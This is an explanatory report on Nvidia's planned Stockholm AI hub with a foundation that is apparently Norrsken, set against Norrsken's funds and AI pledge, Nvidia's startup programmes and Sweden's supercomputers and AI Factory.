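# The Stockholm AI hub of Nvidia and a Klarna co-founder's foundation

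## The companies and the foundation behind the hub

Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's AI models, is launching an AI hub in Stockholm with the foundation of a co-founder of the Swedish payments company Klarna. Euronews reported on 15 October 2026 that selected Swedish startups working on health and climate will share a building with Nvidia staff and a biotechnology demonstration lab (*Nvidia joins Klarna co-founder’s foundation to launch Stockholm AI hub*).

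The foundation is very probably Norrsken, which the Klarna co-founder Niklas Adalberth set up in Stockholm in 2016. Norrsken runs a shared workplace in the city for startups with social and environmental aims. Silicon Canals reported that Norrsken's venture fund had announced an AI hackathon (a contest in which teams build software over a few days) with Nvidia among the partners. The identification is an inference from these facts.

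### Klarna and Niklas Adalberth

Adalberth started Klarna in Stockholm in 2005 with Sebastian Siemiatkowski and Victor Jacobsson, two childhood friends who studied with him at the Stockholm School of Economics. The usual account names only these three as founders, but the venture capital firm Creandum, which invested in Klarna, also lists Evgenii Kondratev.

Klarna's original business dealt with a lack of trust between online shoppers and shops. Shoppers did not want to pay for goods they had never seen, and shops did not want to send goods to strangers who had not paid. Creandum's *Making online shopping easy and hassle-free* explains that the shopper pays after receiving the order, while Klarna takes on the risk of fraud or non-payment, so the retailer gets its money either way. This model is now known as "buy now, pay later". Klarna has since become a bank, trades on the New York Stock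 Exchange and had revenue of $3.5 billion in 2025.

Adalberth was Klarna's deputy chief executive and sat on its board, according to the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *Niklas Adalberth*. He gave up his operational role in 2015, but Esade, a Spanish business school, dates his departure to 2016 in *Niklas Adalberth, entrepreneur and founder of the Norrsken Foundation* (2024), published when it gave him an award. "Klarna didn't feel meaningful any longer," he told Darrah (2019) in *Klarna cofounder Niklas Adalberth’s Norrsken Foundation launches €100m impact fund*, adding that he wanted to use his skills to support startups with a social purpose.

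### The donations

Norrsken began in June 2016 with $20 million from Adalberth. In December 2017 he committed another $62 million, according to Wealth and Society's *Niklas Adalberth, Founder Norrsken Foundation*, bringing the total to $82 million.

The World Economic Forum's *Niklas Adalberth* gives a much larger figure of $125 million, donated "to found" the organisation. Unlike the $82 million, this total has no dates attached. The profile is also undated, but it describes Norrsken's Rwandan premises as about to open, so it was written between June 2019, when Norrsken announced them, and December 2021, when they opened. The difference between the two figures remains unexplained. Adalberth may have given more after 2017, or the larger total may include money he put into Norrsken's investment funds as well as gifts to the foundation. The gap is $43 million, about half the smaller sum, which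 is too large for exchange rates to explain.

### Norrsken House

The first thing Norrsken built with the money was Norrsken House, a 2,400-square-metre workplace in a former tram depot on Birger Jarlsgatan, in central Stockholm. It opened in January 2017. Wealth and Society counted 112 companies there at the end of the first year. In *Co-working Spaces in Stockholm*, a survey of five such workplaces, Björkman (2018) counted 120 companies at Norrsken House, with 340 employees in total. By either count, the companies averaged about three people each.

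An ordinary office hotel rents out desks, with Wi-Fi, cleaning and a printer. The Stockholm workplaces in Björkman's survey also offered neighbours who had the same problems, introductions to investors, and seminars that drew people from larger companies. A hub, in the sense that fits the Nvidia project, is a workplace of this kind where selected startups sit beside each other and beside partner companies.

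In 2017 Norrsken House accepted any technology startup that could inspire the others or that shared the foundation's aim of improving the world, and it gave the second group a discount. It had sponsors, many of which sold services to Norrsken, but no industry partners. H2 Health Hub, a workplace for digital health companies elsewhere in Stockholm, counted four of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies among its partners. The head of one tenant company told Björkman that the partners were its main customers and that its staff kept running into them in the building. Putting Nvidia employees in the same building as startups resembles the H2 arrangement more than the original Norrsken one, though Nvidia is more likely to sell to the startups than to buy from them.

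Members of these places want to be able to leave at short notice, while landlords want long leases and deposits, so one large tenant moving out can cause a shortfall. Norrsken charged 6,000 kronor per person per month in 2017. At full price, all 340 people would have paid about 2 million kronor a month in total, but discounts brought the real figure below that. Norrsken was the only one of the five backed by a foundation.

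Prices have barely changed since. Norrsken now advertises a desk with daily access for 6,300 kronor a month before tax, or 4,400 for impact startups, which are young companies that aim to profit by solving a social or environmental problem. Members can use meeting rooms and a podcast studio, attend monthly events and get free legal, technical and marketing advice. Staff review applications every week. Several members already work in the hub's two fields, including Blykalla, which develops small nuclear reactors, and Medoma, which provides hospital care in patients' homes. The listed benefits do not include computing power for AI, which is the obvious thing for Nvidia to add.

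In 2019 Adalberth gave Darrah a target of 25 houses around the world. The second opened in Kigali, Rwanda, in December 2021 and, at 12,000 square metres, is five times the size of the one in Stockholm. The third opened in Barcelona in October 2023. Sifted's *Norrsken’s new hub in Barcelona* (2022) had reported a plan to house 800 entrepreneurs there, and by 2024 Esade put the membership at more than 800. Norrsken, then eight years old, had three houses at the end of 2024 and has since added Brussels and Amsterdam.

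### How the non-profit relates to its funds

Norrsken also invests in startups. The foundation itself is a non-profit funded by membership fees, donations, contributions from partners and returns from its funds. Silicon Canals reports that it puts any surplus into new projects and pays nothing out to its founder. The funds around it are ordinary investment funds that apply social criteria when choosing companies. They give startups money in return for equity, or part ownership. If a fund puts $500,000 into a company that is worth $5 million after the investment, it owns a tenth of the company and profits only if someone later buys that tenth for more.

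Norrsken's investing started small. Björkman found that it was backing promising companies in 2017 through a subsidiary, Founders Fund. None of the other four workplaces did this. Adalberth later told Darrah that the early fund was something of an experiment, because Norrsken did not know whether many impact startups existed. Norrsken VC followed in 2019. It aimed to raise €100 million, had raised €61 million by that December and finished fundraising in 2021 with €125 million. A second fund reached €320 million in 2024.

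Much of Norrsken's money came from outside investors. The backers of Norrsken VC include the European Investment Fund (an arm of the EU) and the Nordic banks Nordea and SEB. By 2024 Norrsken had five funds with more than $750 million in total, according to Brilliant Minds' *Niklas Adalberth*, which is six times the higher estimate of Adalberth's own donations. The funds' investors expect a return, so Norrsken VC's pledges, such as its later one of €300 million for startups using AI, are promises to buy stakes in companies rather than give grants.

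Norrsken VC screens companies for social impact by measuring it. Agate Freimane, one of the four partners who ran the fund at its launch, told Darrah that a company struggling to measure its impact probably was not an impact company. The standard example was Karma, whose app sells surplus food from restaurants. Each meal sold would otherwise have been thrown away, so the carbon dioxide saved can be estimated from the number of meals. The method suits a food app better than an early drug discovery company, whose benefits may be ten years away if they arrive at all.

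Adalberth's stated goal is the "impact unicorn", a company worth over a billion dollars that also does good for millions of people. When he accepted the Esade award in 2024, he named two founders as models. One was Peter Carlsson of the battery maker Northvolt, which went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025.

Norrsken also runs an accelerator programme for startups. A startup can stay in a hub for years, but an accelerator is a fixed-length course of training, mentoring and introductions. Norrsken's began in 2021 and invests in about 20 young companies a year. Accelerators vary in length and not all take a stake, but the format is fairly standard. In the *AI Launchpad*, which Stockholm's technical university, KTH, offers with partners in five other European cities, startups spend 12 weeks at a local site and two weeks at another site learning about a new market, and then present themselves at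 a joint demonstration day.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, and contracts out their manufacture, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. The chips were first used to draw video games, which requires running the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once. Neural networks also require many similar calculations that can run at the same time. One step inside a language model might multiply a list of 4,096 numbers by a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which takes nearly 17 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A conventional processor divides them among a few dozen fast cores, while a GPU spreads them over thousands of simpler ones.

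Memory matters as much as speed. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running such a model at that precision therefore takes at least two H100s, and training it takes many more, because the system must also store the corrections to every parameter. The chips have to exchange data constantly, which is why Nvidia also sells networking equipment and whole supercomputers. NVIDIA's *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges* describes Denmark's Gefion, which links 1,528 H100s over Nvidia's own network.

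This processing capacity is generally called compute. Users usually rent it or are allocated it in GPU hours, each equal to one GPU running for one hour. Gefion can supply at most 36,672 GPU hours a day. A startup that adapts an existing model on eight GPUs for two weeks uses 2,688.

Few startups buy the chips. Instead, they rent computing time from cloud companies that have bought the hardware from Nvidia. In June 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that European technology and cloud companies, including Mistral AI, Nebius and Nscale, would install more than 3,000 exaflops of its newer Blackwell systems (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). It named startups among the intended users. Startups' spending therefore usually reaches Nvidia indirectly, when cloud companies order more chips.

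Nvidia's software makes it hard to switch to other chips. In 2007 the company released CUDA, a set of tools that lets programmers use a GPU for general calculation and not just for graphics. Nearly two decades of code now depends on it. A founder who trains a model in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for AI, may never write CUDA code, but on Nvidia hardware PyTorch uses Nvidia's libraries for the heavy arithmetic. A startup can move to competing chips from AMD or Google, which have their own software, but it then has to test everything again and rewrite whatever its engineers had tuned for Nvidia. That can take a month, which a company of three people could better spend on other work.

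Nvidia also publishes software for particular fields, including two that match the Stockholm hub's themes: BioNeMo for drug discovery and Earth-2 for weather and climate modelling. It also releases the Nemotron family of AI models, which Nordic researchers will adapt on a new Swedish supercomputer, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026).

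### The Inception programme

Nvidia has run a startup program called Inception, which is free to join, since 2016. Applicants must have incorporated less than ten years ago, employ at least one developer and have a working website. Consultancies, cloud providers and publicly listed companies cannot join.

Members get training credits, technical advice, discounts on some Nvidia hardware and software, and offers of cloud credit from Nvidia's partners. Nvidia also introduces them to investors. Its events for startups have a similar purpose. One that it advertises has a keynote, followed by three sessions run by investors and an hour of networking.

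Nvidia takes no equity in return for Inception membership. It does invest in startups, both directly and through its venture arm, NVentures, but it negotiates those deals separately with each company. Inception resembles an accelerator programme but is not one, because it has no intake dates or final presentation. Membership does not guarantee an allocation of GPU hours. A member that uses up its credits pays for compute like anyone else, and by then its engineers have probably built the product on Nvidia's software.

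## Norrsken's AI pledge and Nvidia's Swedish partnerships, 2023 to mid-2026

Norrsken's largest commitment to AI before the Stockholm hub came in June 2025, when three of its funds pledged to invest €300 million in European startups that use AI to solve problems in climate, health, food, education and society. They made the pledge in an open letter, Norrsken VC's *We're pledging to invest €300m in AI that actually matters* (2025). Reuters' *Swedish investor Norrsken earmarks $348 million for 'AI for good'* (2025) reported that Norrsken's funds had combined assets of more than $1 billion, so the pledge equalled roughly a third of that.

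### The open letter

The letter's argument is more commercial than charitable. Investors put over $110 billion into AI startups in 2024, about a third of all venture capital worldwide. Norrsken's partners thought most of this money was going toward productivity and convenience, and complained that people were mainly using AI "to optimize clicks and automate emails". They expected 80% of AI startups to disappear and the rest to survive because they solved real problems. The partners concluded that the biggest returns would come from energy, healthcare, education and food, because the biggest problems are in those fields.

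The partners also argued that investors had not done this already because most global problems used to be too complex, fragmented or expensive for a startup to take on. They said AI can now help run whole energy systems, speed up drug discovery and detect diseases earlier, and they invited readers to imagine 100 million virtual healthcare workers. For comparison, the World Health Organization expects a global shortage of 10 to 18 million healthcare workers by 2030.

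Norrsken gave no source for the 80% figure, and the rest of its claim fits the dot-com boom poorly. Most internet startups of the late 1990s disappeared, but Amazon survived by making shopping convenient and Google by selling advertisements that people click on. Klarna, whose shares funded Norrsken, also sells convenience.

A big problem also doesn't guarantee a big market. A company that prevents strokes may save a health service money ten years later without receiving a share of it. The argument is stronger when the customer gets the saving directly. One of the letter's examples is Juna.ai, a German company whose software runs factory production lines more efficiently and, by Norrsken's account, can cut their energy costs by 30%. The factory that buys the software also pays the energy bill, so it has a financial reason to reduce emissions.

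Another example is alcemy, which Norrsken credits with cutting carbon dioxide emissions from cement production by 65%, without giving a baseline. More than half of cement's emissions come from limestone breaking down in the kiln rather than from burning fuel, so better control of the kiln alone could not achieve a cut of that size. Producers would have to put less burnt limestone in the mix.

Two of the companies in the letter supply the AI industry. Submer, in Barcelona, cools data centres, and Evroc, in Stockholm, is building a European cloud service. Norrsken counts them as climate investments because they aim to reduce the energy that AI infrastructure uses. They also sell more when their customers install more AI chips, so Norrsken already had a financial interest in the growth of Nvidia's market.

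### How much of the money was new

Probably very little of the €300M was new money, since Norrsken did not announce a new fund with the letter. According to Tech.eu's *Norrsken Foundation commits €300M to AI startups tackling global challenges* (2025), the money would come from the "collective liquidity pool" of Norrsken VC, Norrsken Accelerator and Norrsken Launcher, the last of which backs companies at the very start. Norrsken has two other funds, but they invest in African technology companies.

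The largest available fund was Norrsken VC's second, at €320 million. It had closed in May 2024, a year before the pledge, as ImpactAlpha's *Norrsken Foundation commits €300 million to European startups using AI for impact* reported. The fund had already backed half a dozen AI startups, including Predium, whose software helps property and finance firms report on sustainability, and Flower, a Swedish company that helps balance the electricity grid.

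Norrsken would struggle to reach €300 million even if Norrsken VC spent the whole fund on AI. Venture funds typically use 15 to 20% of what they raise for fees and running costs, which would leave about €260 million to invest. The first fund, of €125 million, dates from 2019 and probably had little left by 2025. The accelerator and Launcher work with very young companies, which need much smaller sums. To reach the total, Norrsken therefore has to count investments from before the letter or use money it had not yet raised.

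Early in 2026, Norrsken VC told the interviewer for ImpactAlpha's *Wanted* that it planned to raise €350 million to €400 million for a third fund and would start looking for investors at the end of the year. That money would make the pledge easy to keep, particularly as Norrsken set no deadline.

The pledge helps a startup only if Norrsken would not have invested in it anyway. Norrsken VC was already backing companies of this kind, so the pledge may have changed few decisions. Founders did learn from it what to pitch. Agate Freimane, a partner at Norrsken VC, described it to ImpactAlpha as a message to young entrepreneurs to solve real problems instead of building "the next Instagram account or gaming app".

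### Investments since the pledge

By early 2026 Norrsken had made at least six more investments in startups with AI-based products, according to ImpactAlpha, which did not list them. Biorce, a Barcelona company that uses AI to speed up clinical trials, is the only AI company named in the interview but not in the earlier letter. ImpactAlpha called it one of the fastest-growing healthcare companies in the portfolio. Quadrivia, a British company with an AI assistant for doctors, appears in both, but Norrsken VC first invested in it in 2024.

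Freimane also said that Norrsken VC screens for the risks of AI by asking whether founders understand what could go wrong with their systems, and whether their data and infrastructure are secure, legal and ethically sourced. The fund then writes these checks into its agreement with the company. The checks add to the impact criteria that all the funds apply and link to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

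In the same interview, Norrsken stood by the letter's boldest prediction, that founders using AI on global problems will build the first trillion-euro companies. A trillion euros is nearly 60 times the $20 billion at which Klarna went public in September 2025. Norrsken's own portfolio is far from producing a company of that size, with two unicorns by ImpactAlpha's count. They are Einride, an electric truck company that started at Norrsken House in Stockholm, and 1KOMMA5°, a German company that sells low-carbon home energy systems. Norrsken had also invested in Northvolt, the battery maker that went bankrupt. "Without taking a lot of risk, we also don't make breakthroughs," Freimane said.

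### Huang's 2023 visit and Berzelius

Nvidia's main Swedish partners in these years were universities and the Wallenbergs, the country's leading industrial family. In 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Stockholm for a public conversation with Marcus Wallenberg. More than 600 entrepreneurs, developers, researchers and executives attended, according to Weberg in *NVIDIA CEO Ignites AI Conversation in Stockholm*. Huang talked about the startups that generative AI was creating, but the main news was an upgrade to Berzelius, an AI supercomputer at Linköping University, about 200 kilometres south-west of the capital.

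The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation paid for Berzelius, which began operating in March 2021 with 60 of Nvidia's DGX A100 computers, each containing eight GPUs. The upgrade added 34 computers, raising the total from 480 GPUs to 752, and gave Berzelius nearly half an exaflop of AI performance. Nvidia expected the upgrade to put Berzelius among the 100 fastest AI supercomputers in the world.

The new GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory each, twice as much as the old ones. Weberg reported in *Supersizing AI* that researchers had used Berzelius to train GPT-SW3, a family of Swedish language models whose largest version then had 20 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 40 gigabytes. It would fill an older GPU, leaving no room for the text it was processing, but only half of a newer one. The researchers eventually wanted a version with 175 billion parameters, which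 would need at least five of the newer GPUs just to run.

Most of the users were academics, including researchers in a life sciences programme at ten universities and in WASP, a Wallenberg-funded AI research programme that had more than 400 doctoral students at the time. When Linköping ordered the machine, NVIDIA's *Swede-sational* presented it as a way to bring academia and leading industrial companies together. A startup was more likely to benefit indirectly, by hiring someone who had learned to train models on the machine.

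Nvidia has continued to work with Swedish public institutions. In June 2025, the national supercomputing organisation NAISS announced that it would train language models with Nvidia and the National Library of Sweden (NAISS, 2025). NAISS would supply the compute, and Nvidia the software and technical expertise. Linköping University will also host a machine for the Mimer AI Factory, which Nvidia says will have 400 GPUs. The EU uses the term "AI Factory" for a publicly funded centre that gives companies and researchers supercomputer access and expert help.

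### The 2025 plan with the Wallenberg companies

Huang returned to Sweden in May 2025 to receive an honorary doctorate from Linköping University. That month, Wallenberg Investments' *Swedish Business Consortium to build AI Factory with NVIDIA* (2025) set out a plan for another supercomputer, this one for companies. Wallenberg Investments would build it with the drugmaker AstraZeneca, the telecoms supplier Ericsson, the defence company Saab and the bank SEB. Daly (2025) noted in *Nvidia and Wallenberg businesses starting AI venture in Sweden* that the Wallenberg family backs all four.

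The companies wanted sovereign compute, located and controlled within Sweden, so that sensitive data would not have to leave the country. Saab in particular would have had difficulty keeping such data with a foreign cloud company. AstraZeneca planned to train models for drug discovery, and Saab planned to develop defence systems faster. Ericsson wanted to improve its products' performance, and SEB wanted to raise productivity and offer customers new services.

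Huang said that Sweden was "building its first AI infrastructure", an odd claim given that he had come to Stockholm two years earlier to celebrate the Berzelius supercomputer. The new machine differed in that large companies would own it and decide who used it. They set up a joint company, Sferical AI, to operate it. Datacenter Forum's *Swedish joint venture launches Sferical AI* (2025) reported the launch on 1 September 2025, and the supercomputer has been running since late summer 2026.

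### What became of the AI Technology Center

The second promise in the May 2025 plan was closer to what Nvidia would later propose in Stockholm. Nvidia said it would establish its first AI Technology Center in Sweden, where its experts would do research with the partner companies. It would also teach AI skills through its training arm, the Deep Learning Institute. A few weeks later, Nvidia listed the Swedish centre among six it was setting up or expanding in Europe. The others were in Germany, Italy, Spain, the UK and Finland.

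The last clear statement about the centre's progress came with the launch of Sferical AI. Work on the centre "will begin" in parallel with the supercomputer, according to the announcement in Defence Industry Europe's *Swedish industry companies launch Sferical AI to drive competitiveness in artificial intelligence*. The centre would first help the participating companies adapt their systems and develop applications, and later offer training to the rest of Swedish industry.

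After that, mentions of the centre stop. In April 2026, the home page of Sferical AI (2026) offered partner companies compute and support but did not mention an Nvidia centre. Huang and Marcus Wallenberg both appeared on stage at the supercomputer owners' launch event in October, which would have been a natural occasion to open the centre or at least report on it. Nvidia's account of the event, published by DIGITIMES, does not mention the centre. Neither does Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026), although it covers other Swedish AI projects.

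Seventeen months after the promise, there was no public sign of a working centre. None of these announcements gives an address, a director, a budget or an opening date. Nvidia may have started the work quietly, because its technology centres grew out of a programme of joint research with universities and companies, which its engineers could do from existing offices.

### AI Gothenburg

AI Gothenburg, a startup hub in Sweden's second-largest city, moved much faster. Private entrepreneurs started it with the city region's development agency, Business Region Göteborg, and the national trade promotion body, Business Sweden. Nvidia joined as technology partner. The founders announced the hub in Cision's *Sweden accelerates AI for entrepreneurs with NVIDIA as partner*, and Erik Slottner, the Swedish minister responsible for AI policy, presented it at Nvidia's conference in California in March 2026.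 The hub opened later that year.

Invest in Gothenburg's *Companies flock to new AI Gothenburg*, which described the first arrivals, reported that more than 100 companies had applied to the hub. The hub's team had met about 60 of them and admitted around 20, and expected at least 30 on site by the autumn. The premises cover about 1,200 square metres, half the size of Norrsken House in Stockholm, and have room for 150 people.

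AI Gothenburg chooses which startups to admit, without needing final approval from Nvidia or the public partners, and takes no equity in them. It introduces startups to investors, customers and possible co-founders, and holds hackathons and talks. It has no set course and describes itself as neither an incubator nor an accelerator. Its other partners include Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and two technology companies, Aixia and Qamcom.

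The hub also negotiates with its partners for better terms on compute, AI tools and other services. Neither announcement gives the size of the discounts. If GPU time normally cost $3 an hour and the hub obtained 20% off, a startup using eight GPUs continuously for two weeks would pay about $6,450 instead of $8,060. That saving of roughly $1,600 is well below an engineer's monthly salary. The same discount would matter far more to a company that trains models all year.

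The hub's target industries are mobility, energy, healthcare, manufacturing and shipping, but the first companies are more varied. Staer, whose founders include a co-founder of the mapping company Mapillary, helps fleets of robots interpret their surroundings. Konfliktkollen checks construction documents for contradictions and gaps, and Barrion looks for security weaknesses. Pickel works on pricing and power management for vehicle charging, and Cognivity AI builds battery-monitoring software into devices. None of the eight companies that Invest in Gothenburg described is in healthcare.

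Nvidia has not specified any money, GPU hours or resident staff for its role in Gothenburg. Linda Malm, who manages its enterprise business in the Nordic countries, said that startups need "a community that accelerates learning and execution" as well as compute and tools.

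## The Stockholm hub announced on 15 October 2026

Euronews reported on the afternoon of 15 October 2026 that some of Nvidia's own staff will work in the Stockholm hub. In this respect, the hub goes further than AI Gothenburg. Much else about the hub is still uncertain, including the name of the foundation.

### The partners

Euronews described Nvidia's partner only as a "Klarna co-founder's foundation" in its headline. Klarna had at least three co-founders, so this description doesn't identify the foundation. Adalberth's Norrsken is still the best fit, and a statement from Norrsken or Nvidia naming the other would confirm this.

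Confirming the name would still leave the hub's location unknown. Norrsken could put it in its existing house on Birger Jarlsgatan or rent somewhere else, so the desk prices and discounts at Norrsken House may not apply to the hub.

It is also unclear which partner is in charge. Euronews gave its report two headlines, one in which Nvidia "joins" the foundation to launch the hub, which suggests the foundation leads the project, and another in which Nvidia is "to open" the hub, with no mention of a foundation. This matters to startups because whoever runs the hub will probably choose the tenants and cover the rent on empty desks. Neither headline mentions a public body, whereas AI Gothenburg was a public-private project from the start, according to Invest in Gothenburg.

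### Launch and opening

The hub had probably not opened by 15 October. Partners can "launch" a hub by announcing it before it opens and startups can move in. "To open" in the second English headline refers to the future, as does "abrirá" ("will open") in the Spanish version, Euronews' *Nvidia abrirá un hub de IA en Estocolmo para 'startups'* (2026). The German version, Euronews' *Nvidia eröffnet KI-Hub in Stockholm für Gesundheits- und Klima-Start-ups* (2026), uses the present tense, as German headlines often do for planned events.

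The time between announcement and opening varies a lot. AI Gothenburg opened the same year the Swedish minister presented it in California. Norrsken took two and a half years to open its house in Kigali, although that is a much larger building.

The timing of the announcement may have depended more on Jensen Huang's schedule than on the building. Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was in Stockholm that Thursday for the launch of a supercomputer. People from Sweden's startup and research community also spoke at the event. Nvidia's account of the launch, which DIGITIMES published on 3 November, mentions neither the hub nor the foundation. This omission is only weak evidence about the hub's progress, since the supercomputer is a different project with different owners.

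### What the hub will contain

The table separates what Euronews reported in its headlines and summary from the details that a startup would need before applying.

| Promised | Not disclosed in the headlines or summary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and a Klarna co-founder's foundation will launch the hub | The foundation's name, any other partners, and what each will contribute | Euronews |
| A shared building in Stockholm | Address, size and opening date | Euronews |
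| Places for selected Swedish startups working on health and climate | Number of places, who selects the startups, the criteria, and how long they can stay | Euronews |
| Nvidia staff in the same building | How many, in which jobs, and whether they will be there full-time | Euronews |
| A biotechnology demonstration lab | What it will demonstrate, who will run it and who may use it | Euronews |
| No further benefits | Whether tenants will get compute, money, training or software | Euronews |
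| No terms for tenants | Rent, any equity stake, and any commitment to use Nvidia's products | Euronews |
| No role for universities | Whether researchers can use the lab, work in the building or join projects | Euronews |

The value of having Nvidia staff nearby depends on their jobs. For example, a startup running a model with 70 billion parameters needs two H100 GPUs if each parameter takes two bytes. An engineer who knows the hardware could help the startup store each parameter in one byte and check that the answers remain accurate enough. The model would then take up 70 gigabytes and fit on one GPU, with a little room left for the text it is processing. At $3 per GPU hour, running one fewer GPU around the clock saves about $2,160 a month. A salesperson would be less help with that but could introduce the startup to cloud companies or large customers.

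The lab could be anything from a showroom to a place where startups do experiments. Drug discovery companies need the second kind. A model may rank thousands of possible proteins in an afternoon, but someone still has to make the most promising ones and measure whether they attach to their target. The company then feeds the results back into the model and starts another round. A startup that could test its own samples in the building would save money on equipment and finish each round faster. If the lab only shows visitors how such work is done, it could help a startup explain its product to customers, but the startup would still have to do its experiments elsewhere.

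The lab also seems more useful for health companies than for climate companies. Some climate companies use biotechnology too, for example to make food proteins with microbes instead of cattle, but a company that forecasts floods or balances an electricity grid would have little use for the lab.

### What startups might get and give up

The hub's terms are hard to predict from other programmes. AI Gothenburg and Nvidia's Inception programme take no equity in their startups, but Norrsken's accelerator invests in the companies it accepts. If Norrsken is the foundation, it could run the hub purely as a workplace or use it to find companies for its funds.

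Evertiq's *Nvidia ska hjälpa svenska småföretag att utveckla AI* (2026) describes a separate Nvidia project reported on the same day, an accelerator programme that Nvidia is starting with Sweden's AI Factory. The programme will help startups and other small and medium-sized companies turn early AI trials into systems they can use in their business. These benefits are separate from the hub's. A startup may be able to take part in both projects, but joining one does not include a place in the other.

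Swedish startups can already apply to join Inception or rent a desk at Norrsken House. The hub clearly adds regular contact with Nvidia's staff and, for companies allowed to use it, the lab. In early December 2026, it was still unclear whether any startup had moved in.

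## The supercomputer and startup programme launched the same week

Two other Nvidia projects became public in Sweden on the same day as the hub. Sferical One is a private supercomputer for some of the country's largest companies. Most startups will be able to use only the other project, an accelerator programme with Sweden AI Factory, a publicly funded centre that already gives startups and researchers free supercomputer time.

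### Sferical One

Sferical One grew out of the plan that the Wallenberg companies made with Nvidia in May 2025. AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, SEB and Wallenberg Investments jointly own the supercomputer, and the bearing manufacturer SKF has joined them as a "strategic partner". Dagens PS put the estimated cost at more than 1 billion kronor, or about €90 million. The machine is in Linköping and had been running since late summer when it was formally launched in a Stockholm concert hall on 15 October.

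The computer has 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks of 72, the number its owners had planned in 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe. Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a rack closely enough for them to work on one large model together. Sferical AI, which runs the machine, has not disclosed how fast the machine is. ServerNews' *В Швеции появился суперкомпьютер Sferical One на базе NVIDIA DGX GB300* (2026) puts the theoretical maximum at 11.5 exaflops if each number takes up one byte. Real jobs run slower because the chips spend some time waiting for data.

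The supercomputer cost 1 billion kronor, or roughly 870,000 kronor per GPU with the rest of the system included. Because the companies share the cost, they don't each have to build a machine. Their plans have become a little more specific since 2025. AstraZeneca now wants more personalised drugs, Ericsson is looking at large general-purpose models for telecoms, and Saab talked at the launch about predicting how certain scenarios will unfold. SKF wants to predict when machine parts will fail.

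### Who can use Sferical One

Nvidia and the owners describe the machine's users differently. Nvidia said in its account of the launch, which DIGITIMES published, that Sferical One will let "researchers in Sweden and the Nordics" adapt and run its Nemotron models. University researchers could easily think that includes them. The owners talk mostly about their own confidential data. Jenny Nordlöw, the chief executive of Sferical AI, told the Swedish news agency TT that the computer is in Sweden and the data stays there, so the companies involved can use it for very sensitive material.

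Sferical AI promises compute to "our partner companies" on its home page, *Sovereign AI compute for the next industrial chapter* (2026). For anyone else, the page has a general contact form but no prices or application procedure.

SKF is the only company known to have gained access without being a founder. Sferical AI said SKF would use the machine for research, quality control and new digital products, and would share its knowledge with the other companies. SKF has 37,000 employees and had sales of 91.6 billion kronor in 2025, so its access is weak evidence that a startup could get the same.

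The researchers Nvidia mentions probably work for the companies. Evertiq reported, broadly in line with Nvidia's description, that Sferical AI will build services on the Nemotron models, which companies can adapt and run under their own security requirements. University scientists might get access through joint projects with an owner, and a startup might if AstraZeneca hired it, but neither Nvidia nor the owners have described a scheme for this.

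Small users would take up little of Sferical One's capacity. Two weeks on eight GPUs comes to 2,688 GPU hours, which the machine supplies in less than two and a half hours. Security is a better reason than capacity to keep them out, because Saab and AstraZeneca bought their own machine partly to control who else uses it, and every outside user makes that harder.

### Sweden AI Factory

Sweden AI Factory was built for the users that Sferical One leaves out. NAISS, the national supercomputing organisation, hosts it in partnership with RISE, a Swedish research institute that works closely with industry. The factory started in April 2025 as the Mimer AI Factory and took its current name in August 2026, when it had 75 employees, according to NAISS's *Mimer AI Factory becomes Sweden AI Factory* (2026). It is one of 19 such centres under EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating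 countries jointly buy supercomputers.

EuroHPC JU reports that the centre had helped more than 230 clients by October 2026. Their projects ranged from working out whether AI could help to training large language models. The centre's specialists also help clients prepare data and comply with regulations, and it has premises in Stockholm and Linköping for workshops and meet-ups. The Swedish Research Council, the innovation agency Vinnova and EuroHPC JU share the cost.

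The computing time is free for startups and other small and medium-sized companies. The terms for other users seem to have changed. RISE's *Sweden’s AI Factory Powers Up* (2025) says researchers, public bodies and large companies can take part "at cost". RISE's later *Sweden AI Factory and NVIDIA Collaborate to Shape the Future*, published with the Nvidia announcement, says access is also free for academia and the public sector. Larger companies can pay for what they use on some of the European machines, including LUMI in Finland, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI factories*.

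The AI Factory doesn't yet have a supercomputer of its own. The French company Bull is installing one in Linköping, with 400 Nvidia GPUs, that should come online in 2027. The contract is worth €29.76 million including maintenance (EuroHPC JU, 2026), or about €74,000 per GPU. Sferical One's owners paid a similar amount per GPU, at an exchange rate of 11 kronor to the euro. NAISS and EuroHPC JU will each allocate half of the computing time, according to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (2026), so some of it will go to users in the rest of Europe. Until the machine is running, Swedish clients use existing European systems.

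Sweden has a new public supercomputer, Arrhenius, which formally opened in Linköping on 8 September. NAISS's *Arrhenius* lists 382 GPU nodes with four Nvidia chips each, or 1,528 chips in total. That is more than Sferical One has, although the chips are from an older generation. Arrhenius opened without Jensen Huang present and received much less attention than Sferical One, but it is far more useful to anyone outside the Wallenberg companies because researchers, businesses and public bodies across Europe can apply to use it.

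University researchers have an even easier route. Those at approved Swedish institutions can apply to NAISS for free computing time. The Swedish Research Council's *Apply for Swedish computational resources at NAISS* describes small and medium allocations that are open all year. Large ones open a couple of times a year. EuroHPC JU has a separate call for AI in science.

### What Nvidia adds

Nvidia will contribute expertise in GPU programming, AI frameworks and developer tools to the new accelerator programme, Evertiq reported, based on RISE's press release. Participating companies will also get training and help reaching the market. The partners hope to add joint courses and industry-specific workshops later.

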